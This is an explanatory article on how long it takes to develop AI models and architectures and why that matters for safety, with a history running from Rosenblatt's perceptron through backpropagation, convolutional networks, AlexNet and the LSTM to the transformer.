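# How long it takes to build new AI models and architectures, and what that means for safety

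## What a development cycle is and how to time one

The development cycle of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the work of turning an idea for a model into a product people can use. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. The length of the cycle matters for safety because developers, outside testers and regulators have to find the faults of one system before another replaces it. Writers time different things, so one may report a cycle of eight days and another a cycle of two years, and both may be right.

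### How developers make a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function that combines many small units, which researchers call neurons because of a loose resemblance to brain cells. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each of them by a stored value, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

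The stored values *w* are the network's weights, which software sets during training. It repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Programmers write the architecture, which specifies the operations the network performs and how they connect. Two networks can share an architecture and differ in every weight, so that one translates Finnish and the other writes software. Most leading general-purpose models now use an architecture called the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Its "attention" mechanism helps the model pick out the most relevant parts of the input.

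Developers rarely document the whole process from architecture to product. An exception is the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which covers six language models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, the largest with about 379 billion weights. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, uses most of the computing power, so the team settled the main choices beforehand with small experiments. It used models of several sizes to fit a rule for the size of the training steps, and it chose the mix of training text by predicting how a full-size model would score.

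Pretraining starts from random weights. The network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in the text it is given. This usually takes "weeks or months" on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the international report. The largest K2 model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Its developers then continued with 1.9 trillion better-chosen tokens and lengthened the passage the model can take in at once. Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet fit for practical use.

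Post-training is the later, shorter set of stages that shape the base model's behaviour and skills. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. Each copy trained in a different field, such as web search or the use of software tools. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model, which took a few minutes. It tested the merged model and used a final round of training on worked demonstrations to fix the weaknesses the tests exposed. The team ran tests throughout, including a safety check near the end.

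Release adds one more step, in which the developer builds the model into a larger system. In the international report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. After release, the developer can keep fine-tuning the model without repeating pretraining. In practice, the stages overlap, and developers go back and forth between them.

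### Three measures of speed

Build time is the time from the start of work on a model or architecture to a working system. Adoption lag is the time from the first publication of an idea to its wide use. Release interval is the time between one public release and the next, whether from one developer or across the whole industry.

A hypothetical developer shows how much these can differ. It starts with one team and then hires more, so its projects overlap. For simplicity, it releases each model in the month the model first works.

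| Model | Work starts | Release | Build time | Interval since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | month 0 | month 12 | 12 months | – |
| Model 2 | month 12 | month 24 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Model 3 | month 12 | month 30 | 18 months | 6 months |
| Model 4 | month 18 | month 36 | 18 months | 6 months |

The release interval halved while the build time grew by half. Customers see a company that has doubled its speed; its engineers know that each model now takes them longer. The explanation lies in the number of projects under way at once. In a steady pipeline,

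projects in progress = build time ÷ release interval,

a relation known in queueing theory as Little's law. The developer began with 12 ÷ 12 = 1 project in hand and ended with 18 ÷ 6 = 3.

In the same example, a university group takes three months to get a new architecture working and publishes it in month 3. The developer first uses it in Model 4, and most competitors follow by month 63. The build time was three months and the adoption lag was five years. If the previous architecture took a year to devise and two years to spread, then invention has become faster and adoption slower, while releases have doubled in frequency.

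Build time is the hardest of the three to define, because someone has to decide when work starts and ends. The K2 Team puts the post-training of its largest model at 13.3 days. That figure is the sum of logged machine time. It excludes data preparation, trial runs and queueing between stages, and where several copies trained in parallel, it includes only the longest chain. The calendar time was therefore longer, but the team does not say by how much. The end point is equally hard to define, because a company can use a finished model internally for months before the public hears of it.

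### Variants, base models and architectures

A new AI system can be a variant, a new base model or a new architecture. Developers make a variant by changing or further training an existing model, without pretraining a new base model. A new base model is pretrained from random weights, though its architecture may be years old. A new architecture changes the model's design and normally requires new pretraining too, because weights learned in one design seldom fit another.

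Developing a leading system from scratch takes far more effort than making a variant of an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. To make a variant, some researchers have needed only about 1,000 training examples, which they took from the outputs of a stronger model (a technique called distillation). A variant's build time also depends on the starting point. It may be a week if counted from when someone began to modify the base model, or more than a year if counted from the start of work on that base model.

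The line between a variant and a new base model is not perfectly sharp. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI models for programming, describes continual pretraining, in which developers resume pretraining an existing model on new or specialised text. The result counts as a variant because the developers didn't start again from random weights, but with enough added text the training can approach the scale of a new base model. Architectures also differ by degrees. For three of its models, the K2 Team took the depth, width and attention settings from Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and added a new normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range. In a fourth model, it also altered the attention mechanism. All four are still transformers and carry the name K2-Horizon.

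A version number is a poor guide to which kind of change the developer made, because the developer chooses the number and no rule ties it to the engineering. The same is true of the word "generation", which means a model that the developer presents as a new main version, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5, whether or not the base model is new. For example, the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute share a name but differ in architecture. Falcon 2 11B is a transformer, Falcon Mamba 7B uses an architecture without attention, and Falcon H1 combines the two.

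The documentation does not reliably settle the matter either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the published accounts of 41 model releases and found that only 17 adequately disclosed whether the model derived from an earlier one, and from which. They warn that a shared family name does not mean that models share the same data or training procedures. All the models they studied have publicly downloadable weights, and most came with a technical report, so developers that keep their weights private probably disclose less.

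### The composition effect

Release intervals are also misleading when computed for a whole industry. If eight developers each release a model every 48 days, together they produce eight releases every 48 days, so the industry's average interval is six days. The average is the same however the dates fall. If all eight release on the same day, there are seven gaps of zero days and one of 48, which still average six.

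Suppose further that the industry had two such developers at first, then four, then eight. Its interval went from 24 days to 12 to 6. A chart of those figures shows the pace doubling twice, though no developer has become faster at anything. This is the composition effect: a change in who belongs to the group moves the average while every member stays as it was. With unequal developers, whose own intervals are *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, the industry's interval is

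1 ÷ (1/*T*₁ + 1/*T*₂ + … + 1/*T*ₙ),

which shrinks with every newcomer, however slow.

The same thing can happen inside one company. If a developer that releases one new base model a year starts releasing three variants in between, its release interval falls from twelve months to three, but it still releases one base model a year.

Real data contain both the illusion and a true change. In *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, Segreto (2026) counted the main releases of seven companies. The interval between releases across the group fell from 29 days in 2024 to 8 in the first half of 2026, and he called the industry figure "largely a composition effect". His numbers suggest that composition explains the figure's low level better than its fall. No single company released a model every eight days, but over the same period Anthropic's interval shrank about fourfold and OpenAI's about threefold,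 compared with a factor of 3.6 for the group. Segreto attributes part of this to a change that companies can make only once, from saving everything for a yearly flagship to releasing smaller increments, which is weak evidence about build time.

Release counts also don't measure progress in what models can do. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI warned that "a higher cadence of releases mechanically looks like faster progress". It tried to separate progress from release frequency by fitting trends to test scores, and checked the results by treating the data in several ways, such as keeping only the main numbered releases of three companies or drawing straight lines between successive record-holders. Three of its four measures still showed an acceleration, though those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Capabilities can therefore improve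 faster for reasons unrelated to the number of releases.

### What developers publish

A model's release date is public because customers can use the model from that day. The date work began need not be public, and companies have reasons to hide it, since competitors could infer their plans and methods. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier, although the 2025 edition also revised the questions and added companies. Training data and computing power were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

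The index includes an item for development duration. When Islam and Zaman applied it to their 41 releases, only two passed, though all 41 met the requirement to describe the stages of pretraining. The duration item requires both the elapsed time and the hours of chip use, and some developers who failed it had published one of the two. Even a complete answer would understate build time, because the item covers only the final training run and leaves out the experiments and failed attempts before it.

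European rules follow the same pattern. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a form that specifies who receives each piece of information. Firms that build products on a model receive its release date. Only regulators receive its training time, on request and in confidence. The EU's AI Office gets the figure in days, and national authorities get one of four ranges, from "less than 1 month" to "more than 6 months". Companies also state on the form whether the model is a modification of one already on the market, so a company that makes a variant of an unreleased base model may answer "N/A".

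Public sources therefore provide plenty of release dates but only scattered build times, mostly from unusually open developers or from remarks that companies chose to make. Using release dates to estimate build times can give badly wrong answers, as the example of the invented developer above shows.

### Safety properties

A safety property is a feature of a system that makes harm less likely. One example is a model refusing dangerous requests, such as a request for instructions to make a weapon. Another is reasoning in readable text. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer, and a human or a second program can inspect those steps. A third is a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs.

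These features are in different places, and how long each lasts may depend on what the developer changes. Refusals come largely from post-training, so the short training run that produces a variant can weaken them, and a new base model lacks them until the developer trains them in again. The K2 Team reports that merging its five specialised models preserved "most of" the skills that each had gained. There is no obvious reason to expect safety training to survive such operations better than skills do.

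A model's reasoning is readable only if the model does its intermediate work in words. Many variants still do, though further training can make the text less informative. An architecture that did the same steps in internal numbers could eliminate readable reasoning altogether, and a quick round of post-training might not restore it.

Because the filter is separate software, it can stay in use through several models, as long as the new ones still exchange text with their users. It gives no protection when people download the weights and run the model without it. Developers commonly combine safeguards from training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. A company that replaces the base model but keeps the product name may leave its filter running, but it has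 to redo the safety training and testing from the beginning.

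## Perceptrons and convolutional networks, 1957 to 2012

Build times are easier to find for the earliest neural networks than for current commercial models, because the US Navy paid for some of the work and its contractors filed dated reports. The first projects took two to four years. The gaps between them were much longer, and historians still disagree about why.

### The perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a machine that learned from examples to sort images into classes, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York. Rosenblatt (1958) wrote that the project had run in-house for over a year when the Office of Naval Research began to support it in July 1957. Work therefore started by the middle of 1956, some months before the January 1957 proposal to which the perceptron is usually dated. By the autumn of 1957 he had the main mathematical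 results, and his group began to simulate the design on an IBM 704 computer. Many of the simulated experiments were complete by the summer of 1958, so it took about two years to get from the idea to a working program.

The Navy showed a simulation of the perceptron to the press in 1958. The computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron's successors to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence, which annoyed other researchers and influenced the later dispute over perceptrons.

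Rosenblatt also wanted a physical machine and expected to have one "within the next year". His team assembled and tested it, as the Mark I, between June and December 1959, about three and a half years after the work began. *The Perceptron*, a popular history in the Indian Institute of Science's IISc Connect, dates the Mark I to 1958, which confuses it with the simulation.

The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes a camera with 400 light sensors in place of film. Wires connected the sensors at random to 512 "association units", which fed eight "response units" whose on-or-off states gave the machine's answer. Each association unit stored its weight as the position of a variable resistor turned by a small electric motor. At full voltage, the shaft moved a sixteenth of a revolution per minute. To erase what the machine had learned, the operator had to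 wait twice for the motors to fall silent, about ten minutes each time.

### The learning rule

A response unit adds up its weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold *θ*. Its output *o* is 1 if

*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ ≥ *θ*

and 0 otherwise. Each input *v* is 1 if the association unit behind it is active and 0 if it is not. After each example, the trainer compares *o* with the correct answer *t* and changes every weight as follows:

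new *w*ᵢ = old *w*ᵢ + *η*(*t* − *o*)*v*ᵢ

Here *η* is a small positive number that sets the step size. If the answer was right, *t* − *o* is zero and the weights don't change. If it was wrong, the weights on the active inputs rise when the unit should have fired and fall when it should have stayed off. With a threshold of 1, an *η* of 0.5 and a weight that starts at zero, a unit that should fire for a single active input will do so after two corrections.

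According to Olazaran's doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), which is based partly on interviews with the participants, Rosenblatt published this rule in 1960. His 1958 article describes an earlier scheme, in which the experimenter forced the right response and the machine strengthened whichever units were active, whether or not it had made a mistake. The Mark I could use either scheme. Under the newer one, the operator flicked a switch beside each response unit that had answered wrongly and checked every few seconds until the answer was right. Hay and colleagues reported that the newer scheme generally led to better learning.

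Rosenblatt also proved that the rule always succeeds after a finite number of corrections if some set of weights solves the task. For some simple tasks, however, no such weights exist.

One of these is exclusive-or, in which a unit with two inputs must fire when exactly one of them is on. Four conditions have to hold:

- with both inputs off, the total is 0, so 0 < *θ*;
- with only the first on, *w*₁ ≥ *θ*;
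- with only the second on, *w*₂ ≥ *θ*;
- with both on, *w*₁ + *w*₂ < *θ*.

Adding the second and third conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 2*θ*. Since *θ* is positive, 2*θ* is larger than *θ*, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot find them.

Adding a unit *h* between input and output solves the problem. If *h* fires only when both inputs, *v*₁ and *v*₂, are on, and the output unit fires when *v*₁ + *v*₂ − 2*h* ≥ 1, then the output is 1 for either input alone and 0 for both or neither. The Mark I did have units in between, but their incoming connections were random and fixed, so it would have had a unit like *h* only by chance.

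Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied a more general version of the problem in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They asked how many points of the image an association unit must be connected to for the machine to do a given task. They proved that parity, the task of deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, requires at least one unit connected to every point. Exclusive-or is parity with two points. The Mark I's camera had 400 sensors, but Olazaran reports that in many of the systems Rosenblatt studied, an association unit had only about ten incoming connections.

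### Backpropagation

Minsky and Papert knew that a network with more trainable layers could compute exclusive-or, but nobody had a good way to train one. Rosenblatt's rule needs the correct answer for each unit whose weights it changes, and the task supplies that answer for the output units but not for the "hidden" units in between.

Backpropagation, the method that nearly all neural networks now use, replaces the missing answer with a calculation. It works out how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. For an output unit with summed input *s*, the error signal is

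*δ* = (*t* − *o*) × *f* ′(*s*)

where *f* ′ is the slope of the unit's output function. A hidden unit receives the error signals of the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight:

*δ*ᵢ = *f* ′(*s*ᵢ) × (*w*₁ᵢ*δ*₁ + *w*₂ᵢ*δ*₂ + …)

Each weight then changes by *η* times the error signal of the unit it leads into, times the input it carries. The calculation starts at the output and moves backwards one layer at a time. It fails with the perceptron's on-or-off units because a step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump. The units need a smooth function instead.

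By 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff of Stanford University had developed a learning rule independently of Rosenblatt and published it a few months after his. Their rule measured the error before the threshold, where the output still varies smoothly. Olazaran notes that the developers of backpropagation arrived at it by generalising this rule to several layers.

The calculus behind backpropagation came from outside neural network research. In the early 1960s control engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson published similar backward calculations for problems such as finding the best flight path, and the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the general form in 1970. Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, described its use for training multilayer networks in 1974, according to IISc Connect. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published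 the experiments that made the method famous. The adoption lag is about 25 years counted from the control engineers, 16 from Linnainmaa and 12 from Werbos's thesis. A course history from the Canadian university UOIT dates backpropagation for neural networks to a 1982 publication by Werbos, which would make the lag four years. The right starting point depends on whether one is measuring the spread of the calculus or of its use in neural networks. These are all publication dates, so they don't show how long anyone spent on the work.

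### Why multilayer networks took so long

The best-known explanation is that Minsky and Papert's book stopped the field. IISc Connect repeats this version, in which their critique triggered a long "AI winter" of low interest and little funding. In an essay on the revival of neural networks, Papert (1988) complained that the standard history gave him a role in "a romantic story" with the air of a fairy tale.

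The sociologist Mikel Olazaran offers the most thorough challenge to the "official" history, which held that the two critics had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programmers write explicit rules for handling symbols. Symbolic AI was becoming an established discipline with its own funding and hierarchy, and the official history helped to justify its position. Researchers closer to the work could read the same proofs differently. Olazaran takes the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s as evidence, since people then rewrote the history.

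The mathematics supports Olazaran on one point. The proofs concerned networks with a single trainable layer, and Minsky and Papert's view that extending them to several layers would be "sterile" was a forecast that turned out to be wrong. But his thesis treats the winning side's technical superiority as a result of the controversy ending, so it cannot be the cause. A historian who starts from that premise will tend to underrate an ordinary technical obstacle like the one neural network researchers faced.

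Funding was unequal. Marvin Denicoff, a research manager at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that his office made grants in the tens of thousands of dollars, while ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, gave millions to symbolic AI. KubeDojo's online history *The Perceptron's Fall* cites his account. J. C. R. Licklider, who headed ARPA's computing office, was interested in machines modelled on biology in the 1950s but openly critical of them by the mid-1960s. The book *Perceptrons* came out several years later, so it cannot have caused that change.

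Hardware was another obstacle. The Mark I needed a motor for every weight, and its 512 weights filled a room. Olazaran reports that Rosenblatt worried about this and encouraged other engineers to find something smaller. LeCun (2019) argues in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software have strongly influenced progress in neural networks. One contributor to *The Perceptron Controversy*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, doubts that neural networks could have succeeded twenty years earlier. Computers of the time saved money by reusing one small arithmetic circuit, whereas a parallel network would have needed far more silicon than anyone could afford.

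That argument is stronger against special-purpose machines than against simulation. Rosenblatt's last big project, a speech recogniser called Tobermory, had 12,000 weights stored in magnetic cores. His team built it between 1961 and 1967. That was too long, because general-purpose digital computers improved so quickly that by the end they could simulate perceptrons faster than purpose-built machines could run them.

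The technical obstacle was the lack of a method for training multilayer networks. In its table of contents, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls the training of these networks a "reverse salient", a term historians of technology use for the lagging part that holds back a whole system. Rosenblatt did study networks with several trainable layers, but his thesis describes that work as largely programmatic, meaning it set out a plan more than it produced results.

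The dates help to sort these explanations. The control engineers' calculations were in print for most of the 1960s, so the mathematics itself was less of an obstacle than its absence from neural network research. More money in that decade might only have bought bigger perceptrons, although it might also have paid for someone to make the connection sooner. In the 1970s the general form existed too, but few people were looking for it. The critique and the lack of funding probably matter most for those years, and they are hard to separate because both kept researchers away. Slow computers would have limited an earlier start without preventing it. A small network that took three days to train on a workstation in 1989 would have taken three months on a computer thirty times slower.

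### Convolution and the 1989 digit reader

The perceptron was also poor at recognising the same shape in different positions, and adding more layers alone did not fix this. Rosenblatt had identified the difficulty in 1958 and called it the problem of perceptual generalisation. Olazaran explains that the machine grouped images by how many sensors they had in common, not by shape. Two squares in opposite corners of the camera's view, for example, have no sensors in common.

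A convolutional network deals with this by looking for the same small pattern everywhere. It takes a little grid of weights, for example five by five, and lays it over one corner of the image. It multiplies each weight by the brightness beneath it, adds up the 25 products and writes down the result. Then it moves the grid along and repeats. In symbols, the output at row *r* and column *c* is

*y*(*r*, *c*) = *f*( Σ *w*(*a*, *b*) × *x*(*r* + *a*, *c* + *b*) )

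where the sum runs over the five rows *a* and five columns *b* of the grid. The outputs form a map of the places where the pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge. The next layer does the same with those maps and can find corners or loops.

Sharing weights also makes the network much smaller. Suppose a layer reads a 16-by-16 image and produces an 8-by-8 map. The layer would need 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights if every output had its own weight for every input, but it needs only 25 if the outputs share a five-by-five grid. Fewer weights mean less computing and, more importantly, less risk that the network memorises its training examples.

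Kunihiko Fukushima built a network of this general kind, the neocognitron, in 1980. It recognised handwritten characters. According to UOIT's history, its layers followed what the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had learned, from about 1959, about vision in the brain. Fukushima did not use backpropagation, and nine years passed before a group combined it with his architecture.

In 1989, Yann LeCun and six colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. *LeCun 1989 CNN*, an interactive reproduction, displays the five-by-five grids the network learned. Training on 7,291 images took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 102 of 2,007 new images, or about 5%. It was arguably the first practical application in which backpropagation set all the weights. In earlier networks, engineers had tuned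 some weights by hand, according to Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching notebooks.

The three days cover only the final training run, not the time spent collecting and labelling digits, writing the simulator and trying other designs. Since backpropagation became widely known only in 1986, the whole project probably took no more than about three years. The perceptron had taken about as long, so thirty years of progress had changed what a small team could build but had not obviously made the team faster.

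### Karpathy's reproduction

Chameleon adapted its notebooks from an experiment that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in March 2022. He rebuilt the 1989 network to find out how much of the progress since then came from better methods, more data and faster computers.

The rebuilt network had 9,760 adjustable parameters and saw each training image 23 times. It trained in about 90 seconds on the CPU of a fanless laptop, around 3,000 times faster than in 1989. A large modern graphics processor was slower than the laptop because the network was too small, and processed too few images at once, to use the chip's full capacity. Karpathy estimated that processing all the images together could speed up training by another factor of about 100.

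His copy was approximate. The original images appear to be lost, so he shrank digits from a newer collection, MNIST, to the same size. He also had to guess at details that the 1989 paper left out, and he used a simpler rule for updating the weights. His version made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 originally, so the later comparisons are with 82.

| Version | Passes over the training images | Mistakes on 2,007 test images |
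|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's reproduction | 23 | 82 |
| + modern error measure | 23 | 87 |
| + AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's steps | 23 | 72 |
| + training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| + dropout and a simpler unit function | 80 | 32 |
| Reproduction with 50,000 training images | 100 | 54 |
| All the changes, with 50,000 training images | – | 24 |

The modern error measure let the network fit its training images perfectly but made it slightly worse on new ones. Most of the gain came from two techniques that reduce memorising: shifting the training images slightly to add variety, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. Together, the changes removed about 60% of the mistakes. Using about seven times as much data without these changes removed about a third.

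Some of this improvement could have come much earlier. LeCun's group already had the mathematics needed to shift a picture by one pixel, although using shifted pictures required more passes over the data. Karpathy estimated that the full set of changes would have extended the 1989 training run from three days to almost twelve. That would have slowed research considerably, because each new idea needs its own run. He found no easy gains beyond these changes and concluded that further improvement in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. He also tried a transformer of about the same size, and it did worse than the convolutional network. An architecture that performs best at a large scale may have no advantage at a small one, so people may not see its value if it is invented too early.

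Results on one small task with ten possible answers show that better methods and more data could each have helped in 1989, before computers improved. The task is too narrow to show how much each factor contributed to the whole field.

### AlexNet

For the next two decades most networks stayed small. The neuroscientist Rishikesh Narayanan recalled in IISc Connect that networks in the 1990s mostly had three or four layers, and that researchers "thought 100 times" before adding a neuron.

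Two developments changed this. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009, supplied the data. Its annual competition provided about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, roughly 165 times as many images as LeCun's group had used. With so many examples, a network could have millions of weights without simply memorising the images. Graphics processors, designed to draw video games, supplied the computing power. They do the same arithmetic on thousands of points at once, and convolution and backpropagation consist largely of that kind of arithmetic, so a gaming card could do work that would otherwise have required many ordinary processors.

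Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto brought these elements together in AlexNet, a convolutional network with about 60 million weights. It won the 2012 competition. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Epoch AI's table of notable models lists AlexNet's training time as 5.5 days and its computation as 4.7 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. Karpathy's figures allow a rough comparison with 1989. His network did about 64,000 multiply-and-add steps per image and processed 167,693 images, counting repeats. If each step counts as two operations and learning triples the work, the total is about 6.4 × 10¹⁰. AlexNet therefore used around seven million times as much computation, yet its training run was less than twice as long. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, training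 AlexNet would have taken about 60,000 years.

The same table shows that AlexNet was less isolated than its fame suggests. In 2011, IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory, used graphics processors to train a convolutional network in about four hours. In June 2012, the Toronto group reported an ImageNet network with dropout that trained for four days and used a little over half as much computation as AlexNet. A Google network in July trained for three days and used more computation than AlexNet, but it ran on about 16,000 processor cores, while AlexNet needed two gaming cards. Graphics processors mainly lowered the price, which allowed a university group to attempt such a project.

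The 5.5 days, like the three days for the digit reader, cover only the training run. The June result suggests that the last stage, from one working ImageNet network to a better one, took a few months. The group can have worked on this task for about three years at most, because the competition data did not exist before then. The main ideas were much older. By 2012, Linnainmaa's calculation was 42 years old, Fukushima's architecture was 32, and LeCun's combination of convolution and backpropagation was 23.

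## From LSTM to the transformer, 1991 to 2018

AlexNet took images of a fixed size, but speech and text come in sequences of any length. Neural networks handled these poorly until researchers found an architecture that could retain information from earlier in a sequence. That architecture, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), appeared in 1997 but did not reach Google's speech products until 2015 and its translation products until 2016. The transformer appeared in June 2017, and two other research teams had built influential models on it by the end of 2018.

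### Recurrent networks and the vanishing gradient

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state *h*, which it updates at every step:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*w* × *x*ₜ + *u* × *h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the item at step *t*, and the weights *w* and *u* are the same at every step. In a real network *x* and *h* are lists of numbers, but single numbers are enough to show the difficulty.

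Backpropagation treats each step as another layer, so a passage of 100 words behaves like a network 100 layers deep. Each step back in time multiplies the error signal by the slope of *f* times *u*. If that factor is 0.9, the share of the signal left after 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and training hardly adjusts the weights in response to the first few words, a problem called the vanishing gradient. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold and training becomes unstable.

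Sepp Hochreiter, a student at the Technical University of Munich, analysed the problem in his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, dated 15 June 1991. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's technical report *Long Short-Term Memory* (1996) summarises the argument. The logistic function, a common choice for *f* at the time, has a slope of at most 0.25, so the factor stays below 1 unless the weight exceeds 4. Larger weights generally don't help, because they push the unit onto the flat part of the curve, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. Larger training steps don't help either, because they amplify the influence of recent and distant items equally.

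### How the LSTM keeps its memory

Hochreiter and his supervisor, Jürgen Schmidhuber, built a unit they called a memory cell. It stores a value *s* and changes it by addition:

*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ × *g*ₜ

The cell's output is *o*ₜ × *k*(*s*ₜ), where *k* is a fixed function that keeps the output within bounds. The new information is *g*, and the input gate *i* and output gate *o* are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step with their own weights. Because the old value is multiplied by exactly 1 in the sum, the error signal inside the cell is the same size after 100 steps as at the start.

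Without gates, one incoming weight would have to both store the relevant items and keep out everything that came later. A network that predicts the next word after "The keys that my brother left in the car" has to remember that the subject is plural. An LSTM could set a cell's input gate near 1 at "keys", hold it near 0 for the next seven words, and set the output gate near 1 when the verb is due.

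In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's experiments, LSTM bridged gaps of more than 1,000 steps. The tasks used artificial data, so they showed that the method worked but not that it had a practical use. The original cell also had no direct way to erase its contents. In 2000, Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, which multiplies the cell's old value by a number between 0 and 1. If the gate stays at 0.9, the stored value decays again, but the network can now learn when to let that happen.

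The report's number, FKI-207-95, suggests that a first version existed in 1995, about four years after the thesis. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) published the design in the journal *Neural Computation*. It is unclear how much of those years they spent on it.

### From the journal to Google's products

Speech recognition already had a working method. A recogniser cuts the sound into slices of about 10 milliseconds, and an acoustic model estimates which speech sound each slice contains. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which sounds tend to follow which, turns those estimates into a plausible sequence. For about 30 years the industry's standard acoustic model was the Gaussian mixture, a statistical technique. Google replaced it in 2012 with feed-forward networks, which, unlike LSTMs, have no memory of earlier slices (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015, *Google voice search*).

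Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that by 2003 LSTMs roughly matched the established systems on a collection of spoken digits. In 2013 they set a record on TIMIT, a standard test of recognising speech sounds. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in this history, but the 2003 result is modest enough to be believable. A company has little reason to rebuild its product around a new method that only matches the existing one.

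In August 2015, Beaufays reported in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription* that Google's new voicemail system, which used LSTMs, made roughly half as many errors as the old one. The team had also retrained the language model on donated voicemails, so not all of the improvement came from the architecture. Voice search followed in September with an LSTM trained by a newer method.

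Beaufays dates the first LSTM in Android's speech recogniser to May 2012, which would shorten the lag from 18 years to 15. That date is hard to reconcile with the 2012 switch to feed-forward networks. Sak, Senior and colleagues also wrote in a 2015 technical paper that they had only recently shown the LSTM's advantage over those networks.

Before neural networks, translation software used a phrase-based method, which split a sentence into words and short phrases and translated them largely separately. Google Translate had used this method since 2006. *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (Schuster, 2017) gives an unusually full timeline of its replacement. The team began in September 2015 and had its first results on production data in February 2016. It launched Chinese to English that September and eight languages in November. The team had expected the work to take three years,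 but it took 13.5 months, which fits the November launch better than the September one.

Training one of these models took about a week on roughly 100 graphics processors, less than 2% of the project's length. Making the system fast enough took two months, in which the team cut the time to translate a sentence from ten seconds to 0.2 seconds. When the Chinese system went live, 19 years after the LSTM was introduced, it was handling about 18 million translations a day (Le and Schuster, 2016, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*).

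### Attention

Google's translator also used a much newer idea. In 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le had shown that one LSTM, the encoder, could read a sentence and a second, the decoder, could write the translation. But the decoder received only the encoder's final state, so a long sentence had to fit into the same number of values as a short one, and long translations were worse.

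Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed this bottleneck the same year with attention. Before writing each word, their decoder uses a small trained network to score every word in the source sentence. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the encoder's states.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. In their architecture, the transformer, every word in a sentence attends to the others in the same sentence, a technique called self-attention. For each word, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key to decide how much of each value to use. With the queries, keys and values stacked in the tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, the formula is

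Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ ÷ √*d*ₖ) *V*

The product *QK*ᵀ multiplies each query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results for each pair. *d*ₖ is how many numbers a key contains. Softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights add up to 1.

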